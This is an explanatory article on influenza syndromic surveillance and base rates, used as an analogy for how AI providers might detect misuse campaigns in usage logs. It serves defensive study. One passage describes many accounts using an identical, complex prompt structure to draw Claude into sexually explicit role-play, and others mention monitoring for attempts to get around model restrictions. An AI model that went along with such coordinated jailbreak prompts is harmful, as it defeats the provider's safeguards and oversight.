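# Syndromic surveillance as a model for detecting AI misuse campaigns, and how base rates change what a flag means

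## Background: symptom surveillance, AI usage logs and the terms they share

Syndromic surveillance is a public health method that tracks disease in a population by counting people with certain symptoms before a doctor or laboratory has identified the cause. A syndrome is a set of symptoms that occur together and may have many causes. For example, influenza and many other infections produce fever with a cough. Health agencies count such patients every day or week and compare the count with the number expected at that time of year, since an unusual rise is a reason to investigate.

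Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. A small share of their users are trying to do harm, harmful requests often look like harmless ones, and nobody can read every conversation. A company could mark every conversation that fits a broad description of suspicious use, accept that most of the marked conversations are innocent, and track the total. Whether this would reveal misuse depends on how rare misuse is and how steady the number of innocent marked conversations is. Epidemiologists have long measured the equivalent quantities for influenza.

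### From sentinel doctors to a national data feed

Henning (2003), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, found no published definition of the term and defined it as the surveillance of groups of signs and symptoms, rather than of diseases that a clinician or laboratory has identified. Someone who has breathed in anthrax spores would probably feel only mildly unwell at first. That person might stay home from work, buy a remedy at a pharmacy, telephone a doctor, and reach an emergency room only as the illness got worse. Most of these steps leave a record before anyone makes a diagnosis. By counting these records, a health department can act sooner, but it is less certain about what any single patient has. Henning therefore expected timeliness and sensitivity (the share of true cases that a system picks up) to matter more in syndromic surveillance than in ordinary surveillance.

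Influenza surveillance had worked roughly this way for decades. In England, the Royal College of General Practitioners set up its Weekly Returns Service, a network of reporting family doctors, in 1964, according to *Incidence of Lower Respiratory Tract Infections and Atopic Conditions*. France created a volunteer network, Sentinelles, in 1984. It had 458 participating doctors in 2017, or 0.8% of the country's general practitioners, according to *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care from 1984 to 2017 in France*. The American network, ILINet, collects two numbers from each provider: total visits and visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), a broad category that usually means fever plus a cough or sore throat. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* explains that American doctors do not generally diagnose influenza specifically, so the network reports the percentage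 of visits that are for ILI, not the number of influenza cases.

Around 2000 the purpose widened to include bioterrorism. New York City already had systems for waterborne illness (from 1995) and for ambulance calls about influenza-like illness (from 1998), as *New York City syndromic surveillance systems* (2004) records. Elsewhere, officials set up temporary surveillance around events that might attract an attack, such as the 1999 World Trade Organization meetings in Seattle. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, health departments across the United States hurriedly built such systems. In Santa Clara County, California, triage nurses in 12 hospitals marked a paper tally sheet for each patient whose complaint fitted one of six syndromes. The hospitals faxed the totals at the end of each shift, and the health department reviewed them every 24 hours. Henning reports that participation fell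 sharply once new anthrax cases stopped.

Automation removed most of that labor. ESSENCE, a US military system, drew on diagnosis codes that clinics in 313 facilities already recorded. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began using a national system called BioSense in November 2003.

These systems have had little success at their original purpose. *Deciphering Data Anomalies in BioSense* (Sokolow, Grady and colleagues) reports that CDC analysts examined about 160 anomalies between June and November 2004 and found no outbreak or attack behind any of them. One anomaly was a set of 23 diphtheria records from one clinic on one day, all for small children who had come in for routine vaccinations. There was no known attack in those months, so the episode is weak evidence about sensitivity, but it gives an idea of how much work false alarms create. New York's experience is more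 informative. Its systems were useful for detecting large citywide rises in influenza, norovirus and rotavirus, but they did not detect more contained outbreaks any earlier than traditional methods did.

Syndromic surveillance turned out to be more useful for tracking common illness. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1999 English pilot that counted "cold or flu" calls to a new telephone health line. The calls rose before laboratory reports of influenza did. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) reports that, across many studies, the method gave a lead of two to fourteen days over routine laboratory reporting, but describes the evidence for its benefits as mixed.

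BioSense is now the platform of the US National Syndromic Surveillance Program. When a patient seeks treatment, the hospital sends the state or local health department, or a data exchange, a record without the patient's name. The record holds the main complaint, diagnosis codes, some patient characteristics and a location. The department or exchange passes it to the platform, where analysts look for unusual levels of illness. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, the program covers more than 7,500 facilities and 85% of US emergency departments, and receives over 10.2 million messages a day.

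### What an AI provider can see

An AI provider's closest equivalent to the emergency-room record is the usage log, which stores requests, responses and account data. The log is richer in some respects. A nurse writes down a few words of complaint, whereas the log can hold the full text of the user's request and the model's answer, with the account and the time. The provider can also derive data from that text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends that organizations group prompts and an AI agent's planning steps by meaning and label their apparent intent, to detect attempts to get around a model's restrictions or a rapid escalation in risky requests.

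Such a label is a guess from text, because the log does not record intent. A criminal can send the same request, word for word, as a penetration tester whom a company pays to break into its own network. The log also records only activity within the service, so the provider cannot tell from it whether a user ran the code or sent the email, and cannot follow a user who moves to a competitor's model or to one that runs on a private computer. Some activity within the service is missing too. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its model Claude, excludes certain accounts from analysis, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

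Counting accounts in AI logs can also overstate or understate the number of people, since one person may open many accounts and many people may share one. Anthropic found several accounts whose holders were reselling access to Claude without authorization. Epidemiologists have had similar trouble counting patients. In August 2004, BioSense showed 59 records of infectious mononucleosis at one military clinic. Sokolow and colleagues traced them to 19 patients, 15 of whom had laboratory confirmation. The data carried no individual identifiers, so analysts could not easily tell a second visit from a second patient.

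The choice of unit matters because a misuse campaign often extends beyond one conversation. A campaign is a sustained, coordinated effort to use an AI service for harm, often over many sessions or accounts. One person who asks once for a fake invoice doesn't meet this definition, but a group that spends months producing them through forty accounts does, even if each request looks like ordinary office work.

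Among published practices, Clio comes closest to a syndrome count on usage logs. The tool extracts features from each conversation, groups similar conversations and writes a summary of each group. In one large group, conversations from many different accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The group was the signal, and Anthropic's staff reached a diagnosis by investigating the accounts. They concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, the tool discards small groups to protect privacy, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. A campaign below the cut-off would presumably be discarded too.

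Providers also use sources other than logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's detection tools. It states that the company will identify the people behind an operation only "where the evidence allows".

AI logs also differ from public health data in who holds them. Hospitals send records to agencies that can compare one hospital or county with another, while AI logs mostly stay with the company that made them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organization, observed that many AI companies let researchers test products for harmful uses but gave them no information about how people actually use those products (CDT, 2024). Policymakers therefore could not judge how common different harms were. The organization also acknowledged that sharing chat logs calls for caution because they contain sensitive personal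 information and raise trade-secrecy concerns.

### What researchers have and have not tried

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies syndromic surveillance to misuse in AI usage logs. Related work borrows from epidemiology for other purposes. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes to score exchanges between professionals and AI systems and look for patterns across many of them. The aim is to detect poorly supported AI advice, not malicious users, and the paper leaves its population-level claims to future testing. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) treats AI agents as a cohort, a group that researchers follow over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) frames questions about AI incidents in terms of a defined population and period. AI methods are also used in disease surveillance, where CDC applies machine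 learning to find patterns in its own emergency-room data.

Any comparison between influenza counts and misuse flags is therefore, for now, an argument from analogy. Clio shows that one part of the analogy, grouping conversations across accounts, can work in practice, but it does not provide a baseline or an error rate for misuse flags.

### One table of 1,000 patients

Both fields use the same terms for error rates, which a small example can define. Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic in one winter week and 100 of them have influenza. The clinic flags everyone who fits a broad symptom definition. A flag is a mark that a rule or model puts on one patient, conversation or account.

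| | Has influenza | Does not have influenza | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. For comparison, Getsova and Rangelova give 47% sensitivity and 92% specificity as a rough, unweighted summary for emergency-department data. Four quantities follow from the table.

- The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone screened: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
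- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rule flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the rule leaves alone: 810 of 900, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases: 60 of 150, or 40%.

People easily mistake specificity for PPV and assume that a rule with 90% specificity is right nine times in ten when it flags a patient. Most flags in this example are wrong, because the rule flags 90 of the 900 patients without influenza, more than the number of influenza patients it catches. CDC's 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems state that PPV depends on the base rate as well as on the sensitivity and specificity of the case definition (the written rule for who counts as a case).

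The table also assumes a correct diagnosis for all 1,000 patients, which real systems lack. The clinic can test the 150 people it flagged, but to learn about the 40 missed cases it would have to test the other 850 or find outside data. Accordingly, measuring sensitivity usually requires data external to the system, according to the CDC guidelines.

Researchers already use these measures on AI conversations. The medical information service epocrates reported on a study that used a language model to find mental-health content in a public collection of chatbot conversations. On 370 hand-coded conversations, the classifier had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a PPV of 67%. If those figures describe a single yes-or-no decision, the base rate was about 10%, the same as in the invented clinic. Conversations that belong to a misuse campaign are probably far rarer.

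### Whether a flag is right, and whether something has changed

A flag marks one patient or account as a possible case. An alarm signals that the number of flags has risen above its expected level, the baseline, which may mean that something in the population has changed. A system that is poor at identifying individual cases can still be useful for detecting such changes.

If influenza doubles at the clinic the next week, so that 200 of 1,000 patients have it, the same rule flags 120 of them and 80 of the other 800. The total rises from 150 flags to 200, so the increase is visible even though 80 of the flags are wrong. If influenza instead stays level and a cold virus raises the number of false flags from 90 to 140, the total is also 200. The clinic therefore needs laboratory tests to tell whether influenza or the cold virus caused the rise.

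At the start of October 2025, American providers recorded 41,525 visits for influenza-like illness out of 2,671,960 total visits, or 1.6%, according to CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season*. By late November, they recorded 70,418 out of 2,302,654, or 3.1%. Analysts could see that respiratory illness had increased without knowing which patients had influenza. The share nearly doubled while the number of ill patients grew by about 70%, because total visits fell, so an analyst has to track the denominator too.

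Under the CDC guidelines, a surveillance system with low sensitivity can still be used to track trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. That condition could be hard to meet on an AI service, where a provider may replace the model or retrain the classifier at any time and so change the number of flags even if users' behavior stays the same.

Alarms can also be false. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues say in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that a statistical departure from the baseline can justify an investigation but does not by itself define an outbreak. In England, staff at the national health security agency assess more than 50 such departures every working day, drawn from over 200,000 patient encounters. Buehler and colleagues warn that the positive predictive value (PPV) of alarms meant to detect terrorism will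 stay near zero while terrorism remains extremely unlikely.

Some syndromes justify action on a single case. Acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, is uncommon and serious enough that health workers investigate each patient for polio. Diseases that a terrorist might spread begin with symptoms that many ordinary illnesses share, so Buehler and colleagues do not expect a syndromic system to detect a single victim or a small cluster early. AI misuse probably includes both kinds of case. A provider has reason to examine a detailed request for help in producing a nerve agent on its own, as health workers do with a case of paralysis. A request to make an email more persuasive is more like a cough, which many illnesses can cause. If a fraud campaign consists of such requests, a provider would have to look for a pattern across many accounts.

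## How influenza-like illness is defined and how well the definition works

Every count of influenza-like illness (ILI) depends on its case definition. Doctors cannot easily distinguish influenza from other respiratory infections, according to *Global Influenza Programme*, a guidance page from the World Health Organization (WHO). Health agencies define ILI differently, and the table compares the definitions from WHO, CDC and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). The European wording comes from *Influenza (Influenza A and B virus)*, a page from Ireland's disease surveillance agency, HPSC.

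| | WHO (since 2011) | CDC (since October 2021) | ECDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General symptoms | Measured temperature of 38°C or more | Measured temperature of 37.8°C (100°F) or more | At least one of: fever or feverishness, malaise, headache, muscle pain |
| Respiratory symptoms | Cough | Cough or sore throat | At least one of: cough, sore throat, shortness of breath |
| Onset | Within the past 10 days | No condition | Sudden |

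A patient with a temperature of 38.5°C and a sore throat but no cough meets CDC's definition of influenza-like illness but not WHO's. Someone who suddenly develops a headache and a cough, without fever, meets only ECDC's. CDC's guidelines for reporting clinics, reproduced in Wyoming Department of Health's *ILINet Reporting Instructions* (2022), give the example of a patient with fever, chills, body aches and a blocked nose. The clinic must leave this patient out because they have no cough or sore throat, even though many people would call the illness flu. A patient who only feels feverish doesn't count either, because the temperature must be measured.

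The rules differ partly because agencies want a definition sensitive enough to catch the start of an epidemic promptly, but also specific enough that laboratories do not use most of their tests on people without influenza. Casalegno, Eibach and colleagues (2017) describe this conflict in *Performance of influenza case definitions for influenza community surveillance*. ECDC's longer symptom lists admit more patients than WHO's definition, which requires two symptoms. Habit also matters. When WHO surveyed national influenza centers in 2010, only 31 of 105 countries reported using its definition.

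### Why WHO and CDC changed their definitions

WHO's 1999 definition of influenza-like illness required a sudden fever above 38°C with a cough or sore throat, "in the absence of another diagnosis". Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues (2018), in *Revision of clinical case definitions*, report that its sensitivity was generally about 60%. Its specificity ranged from 0%, when little influenza was circulating, to between 60% and 90% in the main season. During the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic, countries used different definitions, which made it hard to compare the pandemic's severity across countries. WHO held a consultation in 2011 and rewrote the definition.

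WHO dropped sore throat from the definition because studies had found that, among people with respiratory illness, a sore throat made influenza less likely, and because doctors have difficulty assessing one in an infant. In later French data, an inflamed throat was also slightly less common in patients with influenza (54%) than in those without it (58%). WHO removed the phrase about another diagnosis because doctors had been excluding people with asthma or heart failure, which can affect a person's risk from influenza. It changed the fever threshold from "above 38°C" to "38°C or above" because clinicians often round a slightly higher reading down to 38. It also replaced "sudden onset of fever" with the broader "acute respiratory illness" and added a time limit to separate new symptoms from old ones. The limit was seven days at first and later ten, to match the definition for hospital patients.

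CDC made a similar change a decade later, for a different reason. Until October 3, 2021, its definition excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza. CDC's *FluView Summary ending on October 9, 2021* (2021) gives the aim of the change as more consistent reporting across sites. The old definition presumably made the count depend on how much each clinic tested, because clinics that tested more would find other viruses and exclude more patients. Now a patient with fever and a cough counts even if a laboratory has confirmed respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common respiratory virus.

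Sometimes hardly any of the illness counted as ILI is influenza. In the first week under the new rule, 1.9% of visits in the American network were for ILI, but clinical laboratories found influenza in only 42 of 28,951 specimens. CDC concluded that any rise in ILI was probably due to other respiratory viruses. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) now labels the measure "respiratory illness", and a 2025 proposal from ECDC likewise groups influenza, COVID-19 and RSV under one heading.

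### What four studies measured

To find out how well a definition works, researchers swab a group of people, test the samples for influenza virus, and check which people met the definition. Casalegno and colleagues did this with patients of GROG, a French network of family doctors and pediatricians. Domínguez, Soldevila and colleagues used eleven years of samples from a similar network in Catalonia (*Usefulness of Clinical Definitions of Influenza for Public Health Surveillance Purposes*, 2020). Budgell, Cohen and colleagues examined Viral Watch, a program of volunteer clinicians (*Evaluation of Two Influenza Surveillance Systems in South Africa*, 2015). Wesley, Tinoco and colleagues followed pregnant women in India, Peru and Thailand (*Performance of Symptom-Based Case Definitions to Identify Influenza Virus Infection*, 2021).

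The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio: sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, calculated here from the published figures.

| Study | Samples | Definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Casalegno and colleagues, France | 14,994 | WHO | 89.8% | 21.4% | 1.14 |
| | | CDC | 95.7% | 7.3% | 1.03 |
| | | ECDC | 96.1% | 6.6% | 1.03 |
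| Domínguez and colleagues, Catalonia | 10,367 | WHO | 82% | 37% | 1.3 |
| | | ECDC | 58% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Budgell and colleagues, South Africa | 4,914 | Fever of 38°C or more and cough, within 7 days | 89.7% | 28.7% | 1.26 |
| Wesley and colleagues, pregnancy cohort | 5,444 | WHO | 16% | 98% | about 8 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that a flag was uninformative, because people with and without influenza would be equally likely to receive it. In France, the WHO definition flagged 89.8% of the patients who had influenza and 78.6% of those who did not, which gives a ratio of 1.14. Of all the French patients, 38.7% had influenza. Multiplying the odds by 1.14 raises that to about 42%, so a doctor would have learned very little from knowing that a patient met the definition. Not meeting the definition was more informative, since about 23% of those patients had influenza.

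In the pregnancy cohort the pattern was reversed. The definition flagged 16% of influenza episodes and about 2% of other illnesses, so a flag multiplied the odds of influenza by about 8. This ratio is approximate, because a small change in the rounded 2% would change it a lot. Only 6% of the illnesses in the cohort were influenza, but 35% of the flagged ones were. The definition also missed 84% of influenza episodes, so a doctor could infer almost nothing from the absence of a flag. The likelihood ratio in the table does not measure how many cases the definition misses.

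### Why the results disagree

Nearly the same rule had a specificity of 21% in one study and 98% in another. Most of the difference comes from how each study enrolled people.

The French data included only patients who had decided to see a doctor and whom the doctor had diagnosed with an acute respiratory infection. That diagnosis required a sudden respiratory symptom and a general symptom such as fever or headache. About 96% of the patients had a temperature of at least 38°C, so the fever requirement could hardly separate influenza from other illnesses. The figures for cough confirm this: 90.0% of the influenza patients and 78.9% of the others had a cough, almost exactly the shares that met the full WHO definition. The French figures therefore measure how much the definition adds to a doctor's earlier selection, not how well fever and cough indicate influenza in a person chosen at random.

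Wesley and colleagues had staff contact 11,277 women twice a week during the influenza season, rather than waiting for them to seek care. Staff took a swab if a woman had any one of five symptoms, including a runny nose. Most of the illnesses were mild. Only 3% of the episodes involved a measured fever of 38°C or more, so a rule that required one left nearly all the non-influenza episodes unflagged. It also left most influenza unflagged, because only 55 of the 310 influenza episodes (18%) included such a fever. Among the French influenza patients, 97% had one.

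Specificity can vary widely depending on who is tested, even when the definition and the sick people stay the same. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a respiratory infection other than influenza, and 20 of them have both a fever and a cough. A researcher who tests all 1,000 finds that 980 do not meet the WHO definition, a specificity of 98%. If only 25 of the 1,000 see a doctor, including all 20 with both symptoms, a researcher who tests just those patients finds that 5 do not meet the definition, a specificity of 20%. If the researcher instead added 9,000 healthy people to the original 1,000, specificity would be 99.8%.

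Selection also affects sensitivity. People with influenza who have no fever are less likely to visit a doctor, and if they stay home, a clinic-based study cannot count them as cases the definition missed. Casalegno and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have overstated sensitivity and understated specificity because their network left out patients without fever unless they had another general symptom. An Australian surveillance program with a similar design produced similar results for the CDC definition, with sensitivity of at least 98% and specificity between 7% and 13%.

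The South African comparison group was even more unusual. Viral Watch asked clinicians to enroll only patients who met its definition, so Budgell and colleagues used the patients enrolled by mistake as the comparison group. These patients resembled ILI cases closely enough for a clinician to enroll them, so those without influenza were hard negatives, meaning harmless cases that look like real ones. A specificity of 29% among such patients does not show how the definition would perform among all patients seeking care.

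The way each study recorded fever explains some of the remaining difference. Catalan doctors noted only whether a patient had a fever above 37.8°C, so Domínguez and colleagues had to use a slightly lower threshold for the WHO definition. The pregnant women took their own temperatures at home with thermometers from the study, and were told to do so before taking any fever-reducing drug. When Wesley and colleagues also accepted a woman's own report of feeling feverish, sensitivity rose from 16% to 25% and specificity fell to 95%. Accepting chills as well raised sensitivity to 32% and lowered specificity to 91%. Sensitivity was still far below the 90% in France, so the choice of whom to test probably mattered more than how fever was recorded. Pregnancy may also have contributed, since the women reported fever less often than non-pregnant adults in a study in Singapore. Wesley and colleagues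 nevertheless judged that the definitions compared with one another much as they had in earlier studies of other adults, and saw no need for a special definition in pregnancy.

Entry rules can change which definition looks more sensitive. ECDC's definition was the most sensitive in France, at 96%, and the least sensitive in Catalonia, at 58%. Domínguez and colleagues point to the French entry criteria and the near-universal fever among French patients. The definition's requirement for sudden onset probably explains part of the difference. Every French patient had to have sudden onset to enter the study, so the requirement could not exclude any of them, whereas Catalan doctors recorded it as a separate symptom that a patient might lack.

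Anyone evaluating a flag on AI conversations would face the same choice of comparison group. Specificity will look poor if a provider tests its flag on conversations that staff had already picked out as suspicious, and excellent if it uses a random sample, in which most people are asking for recipes or homework help. Both figures can be correct, but the provider needs the one from the random sample to estimate how many false flags it would get across all its traffic. This is an inference from the influenza studies, not a result from AI logs.

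### Why health agencies accept a weak flag

Counting ILI cases takes clinics little work because they don't have to test patients. Under the West Virginia Department of Health's *West Virginia Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet) Reporting Instructions*, a clinic that sends specimens to an outside laboratory doesn't have to revise its weekly report when the results arrive. The counts are also available quickly, since clinics submit each week's numbers by noon on the following Tuesday. The light workload makes it possible for many clinics to take part. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 providers report each week, and they recorded more than 124 million visits in the 2024–2025 season.

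South Africa's Viral Watch program, with 205 sites in all nine provinces, cost about $120,000 a year, mostly for laboratory tests. A separate program for severe respiratory illness, with dedicated staff at six hospitals, cost between $500,000 and $800,000. The hospital program collected much better data on each patient, including the underlying conditions that put people at risk. But Viral Watch detected the start of the influenza season about two weeks earlier on average. It also gave laboratories far more influenza viruses per test, since 41% of its specimens contained influenza, compared with 8% of those from the hospitals. The two programs saw different patients, so the definition doesn't fully explain that gap.

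One of the main purposes of ILI surveillance is to supply laboratories with virus specimens, which they use to learn which strains are circulating, whether they resist drugs, and what the next vaccine should contain. This requires finding enough infected patients, but many others can be missed. In the pregnancy cohort, the WHO definition would have selected roughly 140 episodes for testing, about 50 of them influenza. Using cough alone would have found 268 of the 310 influenza episodes but required 3,532 tests. Wesley and colleagues therefore consider the WHO definition well suited to monitoring viruses and trends but poorly suited to estimating how many people fall ill, for which they suggest a broader rule such as cough. An AI provider might similarly want a narrow flag for choosing which accounts its staff examine and a broader one for estimating how much misuse there is.

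Tracking trends requires a fairly constant sensitivity. Fitzner and colleagues note that a fixed definition allows valid comparisons over long periods, which is an argument against improving it too often. In July 2026, CDC's reports still carried a note about the 2021 change in definition, so that readers would not mistake its effect for a change in the level of illness. A revision can also disrupt data collection. When Viral Watch adopted its present definition in March 2012, many clinicians did not follow it at first, and the share of enrolled patients who met the definition in force fell from 82% to 65% as a result.

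The share of influenza cases that a fixed definition catches can change with the mix of patients. In France, the WHO definition flagged 84% of influenza cases in children under five and 96% in people aged 65 or over. A season that mainly affects small children would therefore produce fewer flags than an equally large one among older people, and Casalegno and colleagues warn that syndromic data without patients' ages may be misleading. Doctors' habits can also change. Viral Watch's volunteers took far fewer swabs outside the influenza season, so the number of specimens partly reflected how many clinics were taking part. Budgell and colleagues concluded that this limited the program's ability to establish a reliable baseline or identify when a season had ended.

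Domínguez and colleagues are more skeptical than the agencies. They argue that influenza's lack of specific symptoms may help explain why syndromic surveillance is inadequate for it, and that laboratories must confirm a representative sample of cases. CDC publishes ILI figures beside laboratory results, hospital admissions and deaths, and advises readers to interpret them together.

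## Why the same flag means different things at different base rates

Readers of influenza-like illness (ILI) counts also need laboratory results, partly because the share of ILI patients who have influenza changes through the year. A doctor who diagnoses influenza using the same case definition in August and January will be wrong far more often in August. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, and a short formula gives its effect.

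### The formula in counts and in odds

In the invented clinic from the background section, 100 of 1,000 patients had influenza. The rule flagged 60 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 40%. Suppose that in summer only 10 of the 1,000 patients have influenza and the rule works as before. It flags 6 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 6 of the 105 flags are now right, a PPV of about 6%.

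The same steps work with any numbers. As a share of everyone screened, the true flags equal the base rate times the sensitivity. The false flags equal the share of non-cases times the false-positive rate. PPV is the true flags divided by all flags:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, applied to a flag. The formula does not include the number of people screened, so a small clinic and a national network with the same three rates have the same PPV.

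The calculation is easier in odds, which compare cases with non-cases. A base rate of 10% means odds of 100 to 900, or about 0.11. Dividing the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all flags, gives:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the clinic, the likelihood ratio is 60% (sensitivity) divided by 10% (the false-positive rate), or 6. In winter, odds of 100 to 900 become 600 to 900, which is a probability of 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. In summer, odds of 10 to 990 become 60 to 990, a probability of about 6%. The flag multiplies the odds by 6 in both seasons, but the summer odds start so low that they remain low.

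### A check on 2,639 patients in Cambodia

*Evaluation of an influenza-like illness case definition in the diagnosis of influenza* (Kasper, Wierzba and colleagues, 2010) contains all the counts needed to test the formula. Between July and December 2008, the study enrolled patients at nine government clinics near Phnom Penh. The patients were aged two or older and had had a temperature of at least 38°C for one to ten days, with no obvious source of infection. Staff swabbed all of them, whether or not they met the definition of influenza-like illness (ILI), which was fever with a cough or sore throat. Since everyone had a fever, only the cough or sore throat separated flagged patients from the rest.

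| | Influenza | No influenza | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Met the ILI definition | 652 | 1,000 | 1,652 |
| Did not meet it | 232 | 755 | 987 |
| Total | 884 | 1,755 | 2,639 |

The base rate was 33.5%, sensitivity was 73.8% and specificity was 43.0%, so the false-positive rate was 57.0%. True flags make up 0.335 × 0.738 = 0.247 of all patients, and false flags make up 0.665 × 0.570 = 0.379. PPV is 0.247 ÷ 0.626, or 39.5%, which matches the 652 out of 1,652 in the table. The odds before the flag were 884 to 1,755, or 0.504. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1.29 gives odds of 0.652, which also correspond to a PPV of 39.5%.

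A clinician who knew only that a patient had a fever would have put the chance of influenza at 33.5%. The definition's other requirement, a cough or sore throat, raised that by only six percentage points, to 39.5%. The likelihood ratio is a little better than the 1.14 for WHO's definition in the French data, but it is still weak.

PPV can therefore be misleading when used to compare how well a definition works in different groups. Among the Cambodian adults, 16% had influenza and the PPV was 21%. Among patients aged 7 to 18, 45% had influenza and the PPV was 49%. Yet meeting the definition was stronger evidence of influenza in the adults, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 compared with 1.16 in the 7-to-18 group. Fewer of the adults without influenza had a cough or sore throat, which Kasper and colleagues thought might reflect immunity to other respiratory infections.

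They also calculated the PPV, the share of ILI patients who had influenza, for each month. The three middle columns below give the PPV by age. The last column gives the base rate, the share of all enrolled patients who had influenza, for the three months with a published figure.

| Month (2008) | PPV, ages 2–6 | PPV, ages 7–18 | PPV, over 18 | Base rate, all ages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July | 4% | 16% | 9% | 9.9% |
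| August | 22% | 24% | 19% | |
| September | 60% | 59% | 26% | |
| October | 65% | 73% | 33% | 59.4% |
| November | 53% | 52% | 20% | |
| December | 9% | 32% | 7% | 9.7% |

If the likelihood ratio had been 1.29 in every month, PPV for all ages together would have been about 12% in July, 65% in October and 12% in December. Some of the figures by age are higher and some are lower, but they rise and fall in the same pattern. A clinician who diagnosed influenza in every flagged child under seven would have been right about two times in three in October and one time in eleven in December.

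### How much the odds change between summer and winter

The Cambodian data cover half a year, while *An Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimating the Proportion of Influenza* (2017) covers nine influenza seasons in the Netherlands. It combines weekly rates of ILI consultations, virus tests on a sample of ILI patients, and laboratories' counts of positive tests for influenza and other pathogens to estimate the weekly PPV of ILI, the share of ILI consultations due to influenza. PPV was 50% in the peak weeks, 5.8% in summer, and 14.1% over the whole period.

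A PPV of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 5.8% means odds of about 1 to 16, so the odds that an ILI patient had influenza were about sixteen times higher in a peak week than in summer. The paper also reports that 61% of ILI in "peak periods" was not due to influenza, which implies a PPV of 39%, not 50%. The "peak periods" may include more weeks than the "peak weeks", some with less influenza, but the abstract defines neither term, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. At a PPV of 39%, the odds would be about ten times higher than in summer.

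The overall figure of 14.1% is far too low for a patient who falls ill at the peak and more than double the correct figure for one who falls ill in July. A single published PPV for a flag is an average over periods like these, weighted by the number of flags in each.

The base rate can also change a lot within one season. Zimmerman, Balasubramani and colleagues (2016), in *Classification and Regression Tree (CART) analysis to predict influenza*, studied 4,173 American outpatients aged five or over who had a cough or fever in the winter of 2011–2012. The share with influenza was below 3% in January and reached 23% in March. They used half of these patients to derive a rule based on fever, cough and fatigue. The rule had 84% sensitivity and 48% specificity, and did almost equally well on the other half. With these rates held fixed, PPV was 1.6% at a base rate of 1%, 15.2% at 10%, and 51.9%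 at 40%.

As the base rate rises, a flag becomes more reliable, but a missing flag becomes less reliable. Of the patients the American rule would not flag, 99.7% would be free of influenza at a base rate of 1%, but only 81.8% at 40%. When influenza is very rare, nearly all patients are free of it, whether or not they are flagged.

### The season as evidence

A doctor who knows that an influenza epidemic is under way has information about a patient before the examination begins. *Clinical prediction rules combining signs, symptoms and epidemiological context to distinguish influenza* (Michiels, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) measured how much this information helps. Over five winters, 138 Belgian family doctors took swabs from 4,584 patients with influenza-like illness. During epidemics 64% of these patients had influenza, compared with 25% before and after them, so an epidemic multiplied the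 odds of influenza by about 5.4. A cough multiplied the odds by 3.1 and a temperature above 37.8°C by 2.4. Fever helped little because most patients had one, whether or not they had influenza, but no other symptom raised the odds as much as an epidemic did either.

Michiels and colleagues counted an epidemic as under way when doctors saw more than 100 patients with influenza-like illness (ILI) per 100,000 inhabitants. Each ILI diagnosis is a flag, so the threshold is itself a count of flags. Few of these diagnoses are convincing on their own, but the doctors could tell from how many there were how seriously to take each one.

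Lii, Temte and colleagues, in *Assessment and comparison of the ILI case definition*, found a similar benefit among children aged 4 to 18 in Wisconsin. They used 1,338 specimens from family clinics and 2,359 from a study of school absences to measure how well CDC's definition separated influenza from other infections. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen child with influenza gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect rule 1. Adding the season and the child's influenza vaccination status to the definition raised the area from 0.61 to 0.76 in the clinics and from 0.68 to 0.78 in the school study.

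The Wisconsin figures do not separate the effect of the season from that of vaccination, but the Belgian data suggest that the season accounted for most of the improvement. In Belgium, after adjustment for other factors, an epidemic multiplied the odds of influenza about sixfold, while vaccination reduced them by only a third. Predicting influenza from the epidemic alone gave an area under the curve of 0.67, and the best combination of epidemic and symptoms gave 0.75.

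Doctors may also change what they do when they hear that an epidemic has begun. Soldevila, Toledo and colleagues (2022) examined this in Catalonia in *Does knowing the influenza epidemic threshold has been reached influence the performance*. Health authorities there announce when influenza-like illness (ILI) has passed a threshold based on earlier seasons. The data arrive at least a week late, so doctors in the reporting network did not know about each epidemic during its first two weeks. The researchers compared 1,000 samples from those weeks with 3,338 from later in the epidemics, over ten seasons.

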